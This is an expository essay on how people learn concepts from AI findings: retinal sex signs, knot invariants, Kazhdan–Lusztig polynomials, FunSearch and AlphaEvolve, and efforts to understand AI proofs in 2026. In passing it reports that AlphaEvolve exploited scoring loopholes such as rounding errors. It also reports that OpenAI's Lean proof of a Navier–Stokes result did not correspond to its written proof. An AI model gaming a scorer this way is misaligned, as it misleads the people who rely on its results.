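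Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to identify a person's sex, using only 3,306 retinal photographs. Its AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new photographs from a public collection. Heat maps showed that the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, influenced the network's answers, but they couldn't show which features of the vessels mattered. The researchers therefore also altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "more male" versions acquired extra vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

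They wrote down 14 guesses from these pictures, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches. They measured each feature in 100 photographs that were new to the network, and nine guesses held up. They then tested those nine in another 400 photographs, and five held up again. Men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

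The second check was important because testing many guesses on a few photographs tends to select differences that are exaggerated by chance. The number of branches differed between the sexes by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 in the next 400.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants took a test before and after about 15 minutes of training. In each test, they saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and chose the male eye. The training consisted of a short illustrated presentation of the signs, then 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each choice.

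| | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and improved by 14 percentage points. Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sexing day-old chicks, a job thought to require long experience. Novices quickly performed as well as professionals once researchers had pointed out a simple distinguishing feature. The pattern, like the ring attack in Go, may be much harder to find than to learn.

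The study had no untrained comparison group. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because participants got no feedback during the tests. But they did get feedback on the practice pairs, so they may have learned from those directly, without using the signs they had been told about.

A rough calculation supports this possibility. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages differ by d standard deviations, someone using it perfectly would choose correctly in a fraction Φ(d / √2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The five verified differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. The largest alone would give 58% correct. All five together would give about 65% if they were independent, but probably less because vessels with more branches also have more branching points. The participants, judging by eye, scored 66%. They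 may have noticed other cues during practice, or the test photographs may have shown the differences more clearly than usual. A comparison group that did the 50 practice pairs without the presentation would help separate the effect of the named signs from that of practice.

### How much of the network's knowledge was in the lesson?

The main doubt about both cases is that the sign people learned may be only part of what the network uses. For the retina, it is clearly a small part of what networks can use. Participants scored 66%, while the best network reached an AUC of 97%. These figures are directly comparable because an AUC for sex is also the share of male–female pairs that a network would get right.

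Delavari and colleagues' participants performed about as well as the team's own, less accurate network, which the team considers consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. But people could match the network's accuracy while using different features. The checks on new photographs showed that the five differences exist in people's eyes, but not that the network relies on them. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind sex prediction as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

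The cancer study has better evidence on this point. Its network averages what it computes from the patches before calculating the patient's score, so a patch with a high score raises the patient's predicted risk. TAF patches therefore influence the prediction, but the network could be responding to the fat, the abnormal cells or the combination. Editing the patches, for example by replacing the fat with other tissue, would be one way to find out. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which found a similar group of patches containing fat and inflammation, warns that such groups can mix several features and may have no precise definition that fits every patch.

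Even the full set of 200 groups left 20% to 27% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained. TAF is still just as useful to a pathologist, because survival data can show that a sign is informative regardless of how the network produced its scores. The unexplained variation matters more to someone who has to judge the network's decisions. In the American patients studied by Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, the network placed a disproportionate share of Black patients in the high-risk group, though some of the patient groups compared were small. A doctor can't tell whether that disparity is justified just from knowing that the network gives high scores to tumours touching fat.

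### Uses in medicine

Researchers are applying the same approach to questions with more clinical value than identifying a patient's sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) looks for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's retinas, in the hope of earlier and more accurate diagnosis.

Doctors can also use some AI discoveries without learning to see a new visual sign. *Multimodal foundation models in colorectal cancer* (2026) describes how researchers examined which genes drove a model's predictions and identified PEX10 as linked to the outcome of colorectal cancer. Laboratory experiments then confirmed the finding. Doctors could order a test for such a gene and would only need to learn what the result means.

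In 2024, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues knew of no tissue sign first discovered by a neural network that had entered routine practice. The 2026 analysis of direct contact with fat still calls for studies that follow new patients over time. Such studies could confirm that the sign predicts survival, but a separate trial would be needed to show whether patients live longer when doctors use it to choose treatment.

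## Mathematicians guided by patterns that neural networks found

Survival data can show that a visual sign is informative on average, but a mathematical pattern can be proved to hold in every case. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), a team of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney, used neural networks to look for such patterns in two areas of pure mathematics. Both searches led to new theorems.

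Each network did one narrow prediction task and could not state or prove a conjecture (an unproved mathematical claim), so none was superhuman at mathematics. The networks learned regularities that nobody had noticed, and the mathematicians supplied the concepts that explained them.

### From a guess to a theorem

Davies and colleagues illustrate their method with solids that have flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Suppose a mathematician didn't know what determines the number of faces. The method would go like this:

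1. Guess that the number of faces has something to do with the numbers of corners and edges, the volume and the surface area.
2. Calculate all five quantities for many solids, and train a network to predict the number of faces from the other four. If it beats guesswork on new solids, there is some relationship to find.
3. Measure how much each input affects the network. Corners and edges matter, while volume and surface area don't.
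4. Use the inputs that matter to write down a conjecture.
5. Search for counterexamples. If one turns up, change the conjecture or go back to an earlier step.
6. Prove the conjecture by hand.

The answer in this case is Leonhard Euler's formula, faces = edges − corners + 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so it has 6 faces.

For the third step, the researchers used the gradients that training already calculates:

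importance of input i = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over many examples.

L is the network's error, and ∂L/∂xᵢ is how fast L changes as input i changes and the others stay fixed. This derivative measures what the network relies on, which may not be what matters mathematically. If two inputs carry the same information, the network may use only one of them.

Because the inputs in this example already have names, the fourth step is much easier than it was for the retinal photographs, where the researchers first had to work out which features of the blood vessels to measure.

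### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a knotted string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the string moves.

The signature is a whole-number invariant. To find it, a mathematician takes a surface whose edge is the knot, draws a set of loops on the surface, and records in a symmetric matrix how the loops twist and link. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain special directions. For the figure-eight knot, one such matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, −2). Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, so the signature is 0.

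Other invariants come from the space around the knot. For nearly all the knots in the standard tables, this space has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant.

One particularly important feature of this geometry is the maximal cusp, which can be pictured as a tube around the knot, thickened until it runs into itself. The tube's surface has the geometry of a flat parallelogram with its opposite sides glued together. One side, the meridian, goes once around the tube, and the other, the longitude, runs once along its length. Mathematicians write the sides as complex numbers, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude, and rotate the parallelogram so that λ is a positive real number.

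The mathematicians suspected that this geometry was related to the signature, but had no formula in mind. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), which gives the full proofs, notes that other mathematicians had defined similar geometric quantities but apparently had not connected them to the signature.

### The natural slope

The network predicted each knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for about 78% of new knots, far more often than if it had always guessed the most common value. This accuracy was interesting because it showed that the geometry contained a lot of information about the signature. The network was not useful for computing signatures, because ordinary software does that exactly.

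Three inputs stood out: λ, the real part of μ and the imaginary part of μ. When the researchers trained another network on these three alone, it did about as well as the first. All three describe the parallelogram, so the mathematicians looked for a single quantity that combined them. They defined

natural slope = the real part of λ/μ.

The slope has a geometric meaning. If you start on the meridian and walk across the parallelogram at right angles to it until you meet the meridian again, you travel one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the slope. With the made-up values λ = 16 and μ = 1 + i, λ/μ is 8 − 8i, so the slope is 8.

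The slope is close to twice the signature for most knots, so a knot with a slope of 8 probably has a signature of about 4. For the figure-eight knot, λ/μ is 2√3 i, which has no real part, so the slope is 0. The signature is also 0.

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the two could grow no faster than the knot's hyperbolic volume. In symbols, there would be constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

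|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ is the signature. Several large datasets agreed with this, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from braids, in which several strands wind around one another before their ends join up.

They then brought in another measurement that had mattered to the network, the injectivity radius. This is essentially half the length of the shortest closed loop that runs straight at every point. With it they could prove that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

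|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

The bound is much weaker for knots with very short loops. If two knots have the same volume but injectivity radii of 0.5 and 0.1, the theorem allows a gap 125 times as large for the second. In practice the radius is rarely very small, which helps explain why the datasets had not shown that the original conjecture was false. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* plots slope against signature for all knots up to 16 crossings in a standard census and for random knots with 10 to 80 crossings. More knots of these kinds would probably have kept supporting the conjecture. The chess study's main safeguard was testing on unseen cases, but here finding cases different enough to disprove the conjecture required an understanding of the geometry.

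The natural slope is a concept in the sense used for AlphaZero. A mathematician can define it, calculate it for any hyperbolic knot and use it in further proofs without the network. It was new to specialists, and its connection to the signature doesn't depend on whether the network's predictions are correct.

### Permutations and hypercubes

The other case comes from representation theory, which uses matrices to study symmetry. It concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Combinatorial Invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig Polynomials*, call important and mysterious. In the version relevant here, each polynomial belongs to a pair of permutations, or orderings of the numbers from 1 to n.

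An inversion is a pair of numbers in the wrong order, so 132 has one inversion and 321 has three. The Bruhat graph has a point for each permutation, and an arrow from one to another if swapping two numbers turns the first into the second and increases the number of inversions. From 123, for example, arrows lead to 213, 132 and 321. The Bruhat interval between two permutations contains everything on a path from the lower to the higher. For the pair 1234 and 3412, the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial is 1 + q.

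In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which says that the shape of the interval determines the polynomial. The graph's points and arrows would be enough to recover the polynomial, without any labels. Mathematicians had struggled to make progress because even modest intervals produce graphs too large and tangled to understand by looking at them.

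The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled graph. They then looked at which arrows had most influence on its answers. Arrows that stood for swaps involving the first or last of the n numbers turned up more often than expected. This led the mathematicians to notice that an interval splits along these arrows into two parts. One looks like an interval for permutations of n − 1 numbers, and the other is built from hypercubes. (A hypercube is the pattern of corners and edges in a square, a cube or their equivalents in more dimensions.)

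Blundell and colleagues proved a formula that calculates the polynomial from this decomposition. Because one part belongs to a smaller set of permutations, the calculation can be repeated until it reaches easy cases. But the formula uses the labels to identify the right arrows. So they conjectured that it gives the correct answer for any hypercube decomposition, including those that can be found from the unlabelled shape. If so, the shape would be enough to calculate the polynomial, and the combinatorial invariance conjecture would follow. They checked their conjecture on about three million intervals, covering permutations of up to seven numbers.

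### What became of the conjecture

Other mathematicians also studied hypercube decompositions. Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the conjectured formula for a first non-trivial class of intervals, all those that start from the permutation with no inversions. The older conjecture, combinatorial invariance, was already known to hold for these intervals, so the result supported the formula but did not settle a new case of that conjecture.

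Progress on the older conjecture is easiest to track by interval length, the difference in inversions between an interval's two ends. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) reported that combinatorial invariance held for intervals of permutations up to length 10, and still called the conjecture one of the most intriguing open problems in its field. By September the limit had reached 12, according to Zeng, Hasan and colleagues in *PatternMiner* (2026). They used an AI system to narrow down the possible counterexamples at length 13, which would need permutations of 12 numbers and a polynomial whose q⁶ coefficient is at least 126.

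An unreleased OpenAI model proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture in full, in a manuscript dated September 24, 2026, which OpenAI made public in October with many others in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) write in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* that a stronger version, which breaks intervals into smaller sets of paths, is still unsettled. Proving the conjecture also doesn't automatically prove the hypercube formula, which would imply combinatorial invariance but isn't implied by it.

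It is also possible to know that the shape determines the polynomial without knowing how to compute the polynomial from the shape. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, had nearly finished an algorithm that does this for some intervals when OpenAI released its proof. The conjecture had been their main motivation, but they consider the approach worthwhile whether or not the proof holds up. The hypercube formula, if it holds generally, would provide such a method for every interval. So the idea from the 2021 network may remain useful to people even though a later AI system has proved the conjecture that the idea was meant to settle.

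### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has argued that the 2021 work overstates what deep learning contributed. He thinks deep learning played a small part in the knot theorem and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He accepts that it played a much larger part in the work on permutations, but sees little difference in kind from what mathematicians have done with computers for decades. Davis also disputes that the networks guided intuition, and says they mainly showed that many possible conjectures were false and that a few might be worth studying.

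He is probably right about the knots. The slope can be written as

λ × (real part of μ) / |μ|².

Since λ and |μ|² are positive, the slope always has the same sign as the real part of μ. Even a table of simple correlations would therefore probably have shown that this input was related to the signature. The network did not show how to combine the three inputs, and correlations would not have either. The mathematicians worked that out, chose the question, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

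However, nobody had done the simple statistics. Mathematicians have a huge number of invariants to compare, and a method that quickly tests whether one set predicts another makes a vague suspicion easier to follow up. A network can also detect relationships too complicated for a correlation to show, and the researchers could not know beforehand how complicated this one would be.

The criticism is weaker for the permutations, as Davis himself recognises. An unlabelled graph doesn't come with a list of named quantities to correlate with the polynomial. Someone would have had to think of counting hypercubes before a statistical test could show that they mattered. The mathematicians got the idea of the decomposition from certain arrows that the network highlighted.

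Geordie Williamson, the representation theorist on the team, argues in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns, deciding where counterexamples might lie and choosing which part of a calculation to do next. Deciding which conjectures deserve attention fits well on that list, so helping with that decision is close to guiding intuition, and the difference is partly one of wording.

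### Does looking inside the network help?

Zeng and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their system, PatternMiner, uses a language model for the whole loop of choosing a prediction task, generating examples, training a small model, studying how that model works, stating a conjecture and searching for counterexamples. The small models range from neural networks down to decision stumps, which make a single yes-or-no split.

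Much of the work concerned Schubert structure constants. Each constant is a whole number, determined by three permutations, that counts the solutions to a problem in geometry. Mathematicians would like to know when it is zero. Neural networks trained on examples led PatternMiner to a rule about descents, the positions where a number is followed by a smaller one. If the constant is not zero, every descent of the third permutation must also be a descent of at least one of the other two. For example, suppose the first and second permutations are both 213, whose only descent is at position 1. If the third is 231, whose descent is at position 2, the constant must be zero. If the third is 312, whose descent is at position 1, the rule allows a positive constant, and the actual value is 1.

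Mathematicians already knew this rule, so the result shows only that the method can find true patterns. In a later experiment, the researchers tested whether it helps to look inside a network. They had trained a network to choose a swap of two adjacent values in one permutation that would make the structure constant positive. Two language model agents saw the network's answers, and each had an hour to write a general rule for choosing the swap. One agent also saw how the network's predictions changed when the researchers copied one component's output from one example to another.

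| Result on new examples | Answers only | Answers and internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases with a valid swap | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
| Pairs with a valid swap in both cases | 174 of 249 | 214 of 249 |
| The same, with equal weight for each family of related pairs | 70.8% | 80.3% |

The rule based on internal evidence was clearly better. It succeeded on 46 pairs where the other failed, and failed on only six where the other succeeded. But each agent had just one attempt, and the same agent can write rules of different quality on different attempts. Several attempts per condition would show how much of the gap came from the evidence. The learners were also language models, so the experiment can't show that a mathematician would benefit as much.

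Other parts of the study give Davis some support. Sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to separate the ideas inside a network, predicted which constants were zero no better than random combinations of the same activations did. Some interpretations only confirmed known facts or could not be turned into a short conjecture. The results on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials came from calculation and algebra, after simple models failed to find a working rule.

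People also had to direct PatternMiner toward a general result. It was looking for constants that are zero but that a certain kind of test can detect only if it keeps many dimensions of the problem. It found examples that needed five dimensions, then six, then seven, and kept going. The researchers saw that the examples might generalize and told it to look for a construction that would work for every size. It then found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

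### Programs that people can read

Mathematicians can avoid some of these difficulties if the machine writes its discovery as a short computer program, which, unlike a network's weights, a person can read. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, a language model writes many versions of a program, another program scores what each one produces, and the language model writes new versions based on the best.

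One of FunSearch's best-known results concerns cap sets, which are drawn from an n-dimensional grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points in the grid form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no lines, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four.

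FunSearch writes a function that gives each point a priority, rather than listing the points directly. A fixed procedure then goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. For example, a simple function could put the points without any zeros first. In two dimensions, this picks (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), which is the largest possible set. In n dimensions, the same function gives 2ⁿ points. No three of these points form a line, because being all different in a coordinate would require a zero, and being all the same in every coordinate would make them a single point.

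In eight dimensions this gives 256 points. The largest cap set that mathematicians had found there had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512.

The researchers learned something more interesting from a related problem. Mathematicians build cap sets in very high dimensions by combining smaller ones, using patterns called admissible sets. When the researchers read FunSearch's program for one of these patterns, which had 12 coordinates, they noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the whole pattern unchanged. Nobody had told FunSearch to look for this symmetry. The researchers then searched only patterns with this symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities, and found larger admissible sets.

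These improved the lower bound on how quickly cap sets grow. The simple function above shows that the largest cap set grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. Earlier work had raised the 2 to about 2.2180, and the symmetric patterns raised it to 2.2202. The gain is small, but it is a good example of transfer because people read a machine's program, found an idea in it that they could state in a sentence, and used the idea on cases the program had not solved.

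FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can develop longer programs. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three collaborators tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. For some problems, they asked for a program that would work at every size rather than for the best answer at one size. Such programs were often easier to learn from, since a general method is more likely to contain an idea than a long list of numbers. The mathematicians also had to design the scoring carefully, because AlphaEvolve was very good at finding loopholes, such as answers that scored well only because of rounding errors.

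One of the 67 problems was to make Nikodym sets as small as possible. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's constructions were complicated, but Tao saw how to simplify them and published better ones in a separate paper. The initial ideas came from AlphaEvolve and another Google DeepMind system, and Tao worked out the final proofs himself.

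## Mathematicians trying to understand AI proofs in 2026

In the work on knots, permutations and cap sets, AI systems found patterns and people worked out how to use them. In 2026, AI systems also began to prove famous theorems, faster than people could read the proofs. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many well-known ones were solved each year. She counted about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. For 2026, she counted 13 by the end of November, all with AI, although one of these is only a candidate theory in physics.

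The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

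On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the gap between the estimated and actual number of primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n.

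*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released a four-page note and a formal proof in Lean, but no paper. The Lean code has about 17 million lines. Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a human-readable version would take more than 250,000 pages.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture is that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a number that depends on all the entries of a square table. The two proofs give slightly different bounds, so anyone who wants to understand the result has two new papers to read.

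### Correct, readable and reusable

After an AI system proves a theorem, mathematicians may know that the proof is correct even though nobody can follow it. They may follow every step but find nothing they can use elsewhere. Or they may gain an idea that helps with other problems, which of the three comes closest to learning a concept from the AI system.

The Riemann proof was correct but unreadable when it came out. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. The best digested was a proof that, under the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time with no outside force. Alpöge and two other mathematicians had written this proof in a form that people can follow.

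Tao's middle example is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The proof starts with a numerical flow that nearly satisfies the equations, then shows that an exact solution lies close by. The write-up is still rough, but experts can see this general strategy because they had expected it might work. An expert who follows such a proof may therefore learn less about strategy than the theorem's importance would suggest.

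The best example of a reusable idea is an algorithm that Claude found for calculating selected entries in a product of two matrices. Researchers have simplified it and applied it to many other problems.

### What a formal proof guarantees

It took about a day to establish that the Riemann proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

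1. The formal statement means what it should. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

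Only the first check requires people to understand any mathematics, and then only the statement. A proof checker treats brilliant and routine steps the same way, so its approval doesn't show which steps contain the ideas. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and results. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 590 days, and they would still have to work out which lines mattered.

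But length is a poor measure of how difficult the ideas are. In September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, though mathematicians have understood the theorem's proof for decades. Much of the Riemann code may likewise spell out published results that Mathlib did not yet contain.

A formal proof also does not guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result, announced in September, did not correspond to the written proof. A mathematician who studied the written proof could therefore be learning an argument that no computer had checked.

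A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Formal proofs are still the best available protection against such errors. Lean has had bugs that let people prove that 0 equals 1, but Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof. Several results without one had failed. Only about a third of OpenAI's October results had formal proofs according to Quanta Magazine, or just under half according to Pagel.

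### An idea that people recovered

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes the algorithm that Claude discovered and explains what the two researchers did with it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, similarly takes about n³ steps for n points. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

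The new methods lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the change from 2 to 1.9992 would reduce the running time by only about 1%, and the methods' enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving. The result matters because it shows that the supposed limits can be beaten.

Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into the problem of deciding which of many given pairs of sets have no element in common. They did this to show that the set problem was hard, but the conversion also means that a faster method for the set problem gives a faster method for 3SUM and APSP.

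A row of zeros and ones can represent a set. With three possible elements, the set {1, 3} becomes (1, 0, 1) and {2, 3} becomes (0, 1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, the number of elements the sets share. Doing this for every pair of sets from two collections amounts to multiplying two matrices. If each collection has n sets and there are d possible elements, each of the n² entries in the product is a sum of d terms.

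The task requires only some of these entries, say n²/d of them. Calculating each separately takes d multiplications, or n² altogether. Calculating the whole matrix also takes at least n² steps, because it has n² entries. Claude's algorithm is faster than either method because it shares calculations among the required entries and skips calculations that would only help with the others.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other multiplication formulas and failed. The formula that works comes from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the algorithm makes new use of something experts already had.

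On October 14, nine days after their paper appeared, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, reduced the central step to a short rule. Suppose that the required entry has two terms, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃),

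where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. For example, let the p's be 2 and 3, the q's 4 and 5, and every x and y 1. The entry should be 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The six products in the sum are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 23.

This looks like a bad bargain, since it uses seven multiplications to do the work of two. But the x's and y's can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett build them from other entries of the matrices in such a way that each of the six products also helps to calculate other results. If each product serves k results, the average cost of a result is

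1 + 6/k multiplications.

The 1 is for the subtracted product, which no other result uses. With k = 100, this comes to 1.06 multiplications instead of 2. The rule also works if the p's and q's are blocks of numbers, so applying it repeatedly gives sums of more than two terms. When only some entries are required, the algorithm skips any product that isn't used in them. For suitable sizes, calculating n²/d entries then takes roughly n²/d^(1/4) steps.

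The simpler proof gives a weaker result. In that example, n has to be at least d^7777, whereas the main theorem of Alman and Vassilevska Williams requires only d^18. With Claude's help, they had also generated more complicated algorithms with slightly better exponents, but they left these out for clarity.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams's work is good evidence that people have understood the idea. They applied it to a variant of 3SUM for strings of zeros and ones, which doesn't follow from the original problem by any known conversion. They also identified where it stops working, which is the version with four numbers instead of three. They suspect that progress there is difficult because nobody knows how to break that problem into smaller copies of itself.

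This case falls short of a test of transfer because AI systems helped throughout. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked with Claude, and Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The papers can't show how much either pair could have done without AI help after reading Claude's original proof. But a reader can check the rule by hand and then use it without any of these systems.

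The researchers also knew the field extremely well. Vassilevska Williams had helped develop the conversions between problems that made the new algorithm useful. A result in an area with fewer experts, or one that used less familiar methods, might take much longer to simplify.

### Results that take more work to understand

One of OpenAI's October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the known approximations is computationally hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, began reading it that night. In messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse*, she described the paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier results without explaining why they applied.

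Moshkovitz asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one important component of the proof was supposed to achieve. Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She could soon tell that the proof relied on a strange recursive code, unlike those that researchers had studied, and she still thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist. An expert with help could therefore find something new in the proof in one evening, but could not understand why it worked in that time.

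People have gone further with another result from October, a faster way to multiply large matrices. OpenAI later proved that the best possible method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Outside researchers have since proved for themselves that the faster method works, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A new proof by someone else is better evidence of understanding than a check of the old one, especially if it uses a different argument.

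Anthropic describes a smaller case that came before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied Claude's paper, confirmed the result and wrote a concise note for other experts.

In physics, too, work remained after a computer had checked a proof. On October 26, OpenAI released a formal proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts then examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier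 human work it rests on. A proof checker can't trace an argument to its sources, so this takes people who know the earlier work well enough to recognise it in a new form.

### Using AI to make proofs readable

Mathematicians also began using AI systems to turn the Riemann proof into something people could study. Within a day of its release, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the formal proof as two much shorter editions.

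| Version | Date | Length | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | November 20 | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | November 22 | 265 pages | No |
| Lean code, readable edition | November 25 | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Lean code, compact edition | November 25 | 76,000 lines | Yes |

The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. Readers can therefore see the outline of the argument, but have to rely on the Lean code for its most important part.

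The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of checks. Letovsky (2026) explains in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* why such shortening might help. Letovsky's 1980s doctoral thesis was about how software could recognise familiar patterns in a program and replace each with a named routine. A Lean proof is similar to a program, so AI could look for an equivalent proof that uses known concepts and names any argument that recurs. Naming these arguments would shorten the proof and might also identify ideas that are useful elsewhere.

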